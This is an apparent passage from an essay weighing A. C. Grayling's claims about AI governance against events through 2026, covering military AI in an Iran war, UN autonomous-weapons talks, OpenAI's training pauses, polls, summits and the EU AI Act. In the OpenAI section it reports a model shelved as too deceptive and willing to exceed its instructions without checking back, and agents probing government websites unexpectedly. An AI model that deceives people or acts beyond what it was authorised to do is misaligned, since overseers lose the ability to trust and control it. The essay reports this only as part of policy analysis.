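The Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas also looks to democracy to govern AI, but he doubts that technology follows fixed laws. In *To the shoemakers and the ship-builders*, he criticises *The Coming Wave* (2023) by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. Suleyman describes a "seemingly immutable law" by which a technology gets cheaper and easier to use until it spreads everywhere. Tasioulas calls this view "profoundly disempowering" because it hides the choices people make. He argues that steam and nuclear power developed as they did because of particular values and power structures, which could have been different.

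This criticism applies only partly to Grayling's Law. Tasioulas attacks a law about falling costs that leaves out people's decisions, whereas Grayling's is about motives, which can change. If a treaty makes building unprofitable, as the penalty in the game does, Grayling's Law predicts restraint. On this reading the law isn't deterministic, and restraint doesn't require anyone to break it.

Grayling often puts it more strongly, however. His claim that these technologies will arrive despite every effort to prevent them is the kind Tasioulas rejects. The partial success of some weapons bans, which Grayling conceded in 2017, counts against it. Grayling wants to rouse his readers, but a reader who believed this claim would have little reason to campaign for a treaty.

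Tasioulas is also closer than Grayling to Isaiah Berlin on values, because he accepts that they are irreducibly plural. He concludes that citizens must take part in choosing between them. In his Engelsberg Ideas essay, *The classical key to the AI revolution*, he recommends direct participation and bodies whose members are chosen by lot, with AI tools to help large populations deliberate. He would also extend democratic control to technology companies.

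Tasioulas thinks this older idea of democracy, which need not be liberal, could give the United States, the European Union and India a common basis for regulating AI. Such a basis requires less agreement than a universal ethics. For China, he relies on the philosopher Jiwei Ci's prediction that an increasingly democratic society will demand political participation. If that prediction is wrong, Tasioulas's proposal has the same problem with autocracies as Grayling's.

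### Where the will to sign comes from

Grayling deserves more credit than the complaint about his missing means suggests, because governments have to be willing to create such mechanisms. Trager and colleagues assume that governments have already reached enough consensus on minimum standards. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist. MIRI replies that this is often true of a policy "right up until it suddenly isn't", and suggests that a crisis, a surge of popular support or better-informed policymakers could change matters. Grayling's book is about the last two of these.

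The game suggests that agreement requires less will than Grayling thinks. Both states prefer 3 points each to 1 point each, so both have a selfish reason to sign a pact that binds them both. But governments may not score the outcomes as their populations would. A ruling party might care more about donors who profit from building, or expect to win the race outright. Grayling's electoral reforms could help, because a better-represented public could make it harder for a government to refuse or abandon a treaty.

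Democracy does not guarantee agreement on governing AI. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* reports that at the UN Security Council in September 2025, an American official rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI while China endorsed multilateral oversight. Grayling could answer that the United States is not the kind of genuine democracy he has in mind, but he would then have few real examples to test his theory against.

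Voters who value restraint could make their own state abstain and also press it to pay for inspectors and accept the cost of trade bans. These measures would give a rival state with no such voters a reason to abstain too.

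## How the book's claims about AI have held up since 2022

Events since 2022 have tested four of Grayling's claims: that people will build any technology that gives them an advantage, that those able to stop it will not do so if it harms their own interests, that the public has had no say, and that better democracy would bring agreement. The first claim has held up well, but the last has held up badly.

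### Military AI and the Geneva talks

In January 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a plan for an "AI-first" military. On 28 February the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. They used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and recommends targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Maven helped them hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and that the total reached 13,000 within a month.

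Maven differs from Grayling's main example in 2022, lethal autonomous weapons, because it made recommendations that military staff were supposed to review. In his terms, the human was still in the loop.

The review may have been cursory. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. Many people could work at once, so each had longer than that per target. But Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time for review was "exceedingly small". He thought meaningful human control was becoming harder to ensure. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts still need to know when to question a machine's recommendation.

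On the first day, a strike on a girls' school in the city of Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not published its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

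O'Connor compares Minab with the 1988 attack in which the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. No AI was involved, and investigators blamed overwhelmed sailors. Grayling's example of a human on the loop is a sailor who recognises an airliner in time to stop the ship's gun. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk comes from failing to check a decision afterwards, not from whether a human or a machine makes it. If he is right, the human's place in the loop is a weaker guide to safety than Grayling's classification suggests.

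The war still supports Grayling's Law, which requires only that a government expects an advantage. It is less clear whether AI delivered one. By July the American commander had reportedly said that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers in November. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, thinks press reports almost certainly exaggerate AI's importance in the war but also almost certainly frighten America's adversaries. Fear of a rival's technology is the second motive in Grayling's account, and it can sustain an arms race even if the technology works less well than expected.

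Governments had a chance to limit autonomous weapons in November 2026, at a week-long United Nations conference in Geneva. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), they agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reported that nearly 100 countries had backed negotiations on a binding ban. But the 128 parties to the convention decide by consensus, so any one can block a deal, and activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy," which is close to what Grayling had told his Auckland audience four years earlier.

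This outcome fits both halves of the law. The states with most to gain from the weapons kept their freedom to build them, and those with the power to accept a ban were unwilling to accept its disadvantages. The weapons have spread slowly. Activists say drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts, but armies have not deployed them widely. This slow spread doesn't count against Grayling, because he never said when the weapons would arrive, but the lack of a date also makes his prediction hard to disprove. A treaty signed by the United States and Russia in 2028 would be much stronger evidence against him.

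### OpenAI's pauses

The corollary held up less well in 2026, at least if read literally. In August, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and to early evidence that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability.

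OpenAI held back its largest training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. It also introduced a monitoring system that added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covered. The company said it would not bill customers for the added cost, The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported.

KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that OpenAI paused training again in September, after its agents had probed government websites in unexpected ways. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) writes that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive. It was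 also willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

OpenAI could have carried on, and it gave something up by stopping. But it had selfish reasons to stop. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a poor product and a legal risk. The company's own policy had committed it to a pause once a model reached the Critical threshold, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), so carrying on would have broken a promise. OpenAI was also short of computing power, and a pause in training can free chips for existing customers. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its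 $200 plan.

The delays were also short. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, sixteen days after it announced the first pause, and its president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the shelved model, came out in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (November 2026).

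Grayling could describe all this as long-term self-interest, since he accepts that self-interest can be rational and far-sighted. But almost any sacrifice can be described that way, and then nothing could contradict the corollary. The corollary would be more useful as a claim about how much a company will sacrifice. On that version, a company will accept a few weeks' delay and higher bills but won't give up its place in the AI race, and nothing OpenAI did in 2026 contradicts this.

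The companies' statements about pausing together also fit it. Siddiqui reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed with staff a voluntary pause coordinated with rival laboratories. Anthropic had called for a global pause in June, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), but said in August that it did not need to slow down itself. It may simply have thought its own safeguards were adequate. In *AI policy window*, OpenAI promises to advocate international standards on "when and how development should slow or stop". A firm that would make a large sacrifice only if its rivals did too has good reason to ask for such standards.

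### Public opinion without public control

Grayling complained in 2022 that people had never discussed these technologies or decided what limits to set. Americans, at least, now have opinions about them. AP-NORC titled its October 2026 poll *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Ferguson cites an earlier poll in which two-thirds of Americans were concerned about the speed of AI's development and 76 per cent thought AI needed regulation. The concern crosses party lines, since almost 80 per cent of Trump voters wanted more regulation.

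Some of this concern has had practical effects. According to figures Ferguson cites, local opposition in 2025 blocked or delayed at least 48 data-centre projects worth $156 billion. State legislators introduced around 370 AI-related measures in the first months of 2026, nearly a third of them in Republican-led chambers. This resembles the grassroots pressure that Grayling recommended in Sydney, although people who object to a nearby data centre may be worried about their electricity bills rather than AI.

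The federal government has done much less. In March 2026 the White House told Congress not to create a new body to regulate AI. In May, President Trump postponed an order that would have set up voluntary reviews of advanced models. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and said, "I don't want to do anything that's going to get in the way". In June he signed a weaker version, which asks some companies to submit powerful models for voluntary review 30 days before release. Meanwhile, Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include Brockman, had raised more than $125 million in a year to oppose AI rules.

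Grayling's complaint needs updating because the public has begun to discuss AI, though it still has little control over it. He described the same pattern in climate policy. Polls are a poor substitute for the citizens' assemblies he wanted, because they record only people's first opinions.

### Did democracies bring agreement?

Britain held the first in a series of international AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The resulting declaration said that many of AI's risks were "best addressed through international cooperation". RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* credits Bletchley with setting up an expert panel to report on the risks and giving companies a place to present their safety plans. More companies presented plans at Seoul in May 2024. The companies' promises were voluntary, as OpenAI's *Paris Summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) states.

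France shifted the emphasis from safety to investment when it hosted the Paris AI summit in February 2025. President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in AI, and participants had to present their safety work in hotels around the city. US Vice President JD Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the final declaration.

In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the declaration's attention to jobs and human rights, which they preferred to Bletchley's focus on existential threats. But they concluded that the summit had shown "the absence of a unified democratic consensus on AI regulation". RUSI's commentary advised against trying to steer the next summit, which India was to host, back to Bletchley's goals. It recommended separate, narrower talks on security,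 which the United States might find easier to accept.

The United Nations has since created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The London policy institute Chatham House sees them as useful signs of willingness to talk, but points out that the UN generally cannot override governments on technology and that its search for consensus tends to weaken its agreements. It expects lasting rules to emerge only in response to a crisis.

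The European Union's AI Act, finalised in 2024, is the best evidence for Grayling's view of democracy. An alliance of democracies adopted it as binding law, and it has changed what companies do. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out practices for models the Act covers. It uses legal thresholds for computing power, which the company's own safety policy does not depend on.

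The Act's influence has limits. Chatham House says few countries outside the EU have followed its approach. It also contrasts the €1 billion allocated to implement and enforce the Act with the $527 billion that the largest data-centre companies were expected to invest in 2026. Most major AI companies have agreed to follow the accompanying code of practice, but it is not binding. The EU has also abandoned a separate directive on liability for harm caused by AI.

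Even the Act's history counts partly against Grayling. Germany elects its parliament by proportional representation and has the kind of coalition government he admires, yet it and France successfully lobbied to weaken the Act's requirements for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which developers build other products. Both governments feared for their countries' competitiveness.

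The Geneva talks also suggest that a country's position depended more on what it stood to lose than on how it chose its government. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on autonomous weapons. The first four and New Zealand elect their main chambers by proportional representation, which gives Grayling's remedy some support. But none of the seven is among the leading developers of AI weapons, so they had little to lose from restraint. The United States and Russia have very different political systems, yet both wanted fewer restrictions. This is good evidence for Grayling's Law, but it counts against his remedy.

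Any agreement on the most advanced AI would have to include China, and the record of 2026 is mixed. Ferguson doubts that the May summit in Beijing did much to reassure President Xi Jinping about American intentions. In July Trump said that whoever won the AI race was "probably going to win, period". The same month Xi called for measures to prevent AI risks. Greminger (2026), in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, thought both countries appeared to be exploring ways to keep the most powerful models from malicious users. Chatham House is less hopeful, arguing that the United States sees no reason to bind its industry by treaty and that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to its models.

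Martin Wolf, the Financial Times columnist, nonetheless wants the two countries to agree on an AI disarmament treaty. In his column *Why the world must agree to regulate AI*, published under that title in The Irish Times, he argues that everyone in a democracy has a right to help decide how to manage dangerous technology, and he hopes that public worry will create room for regulation. But he expects the attempt to regulate AI to fail.

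Ferguson also wants an arms-control agreement but sees little sign of one. He argues that China has reason to negotiate now because it is behind, and that America cannot afford an uncontrolled arms race because it already spends more on interest than on defence. He doubts, however, that Trump or his successor has the skill to negotiate a deal. Under his proposal, the two leading powers would use their shared dominance to stop dangerous models from spreading, much as the nuclear powers did with the bomb.

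Neither Ferguson's case nor Greminger's requires the universal ethics that Grayling thought necessary. Greminger argues that a shared sense of threat may be enough, and points out that states with very different worldviews have cooperated on the ozone layer and nuclear proliferation. Chatham House is closer to Grayling, since it says that shared values make agreement easier and are in decline. But it also cites the AI scholar Anton Leicht's view that alliances based on economic interests may eventually be stronger than those based on values.

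### Grayling on AI since the book

Grayling's statements about AI have become more alarmed. Jacobsen interviewed him for The Humanist magazine after the philosopher Daniel Dennett died in 2024. In the interview, *Humanism, Dennett, and AI*, Grayling compared the arrival of systems like ChatGPT to a bomb whose smoke and dust had not yet cleared, and said that few sensible ways of managing AI were on the horizon. He expected AI to expand creative possibilities, but he worried that students would lose the benefit of finding things out and reasoning for themselves.

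Grayling thought developers should build AI systems with a prohibition on harming people and the environment. He acknowledged that a system might escape its makers' constraints and harm people, as in the worst case he had described on New Zealand radio. He added that people remain ethically responsible however much machinery they use. He did not explain what would make a company include this safeguard if a rival gained by leaving it out.

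By the summer of 2026, Grayling was describing chatbots as mimics assembled from other people's words. In *Ultimate Things*, an essay on his Substack newsletter, he writes that there is "no one home" in them, so nobody can harm or insult them, but they can mislead people and even cause deaths. He asks whether their makers should be held responsible for this when the makers themselves say they do not fully understand how the systems work. He still sees many good uses for AI and wants people to master it as their ancestors tamed wild horses, but he now considers restraint "beyond urgent".

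The essay adds a motive to those in Grayling's Law. He suspects that the richest technology executives may no longer care about more profit and are driven instead by a lust to "Be First". If so, fines and lost sales would deter them less than Grayling's Law implies, and a treaty would have to ensure that nobody could win the race by breaking it.

Grayling asks why "nothing is being done" and insists that the question is not rhetorical. He exaggerates, since the EU had already passed its law, though OpenAI's pauses came later. He advises people to put screens aside and enjoy food, wine, reading and the company of friends, which he thinks could help restore civilised public discussion. This would do little to change what companies and armies build, and the essay does not mention the electoral reforms he called the real key in 2022.
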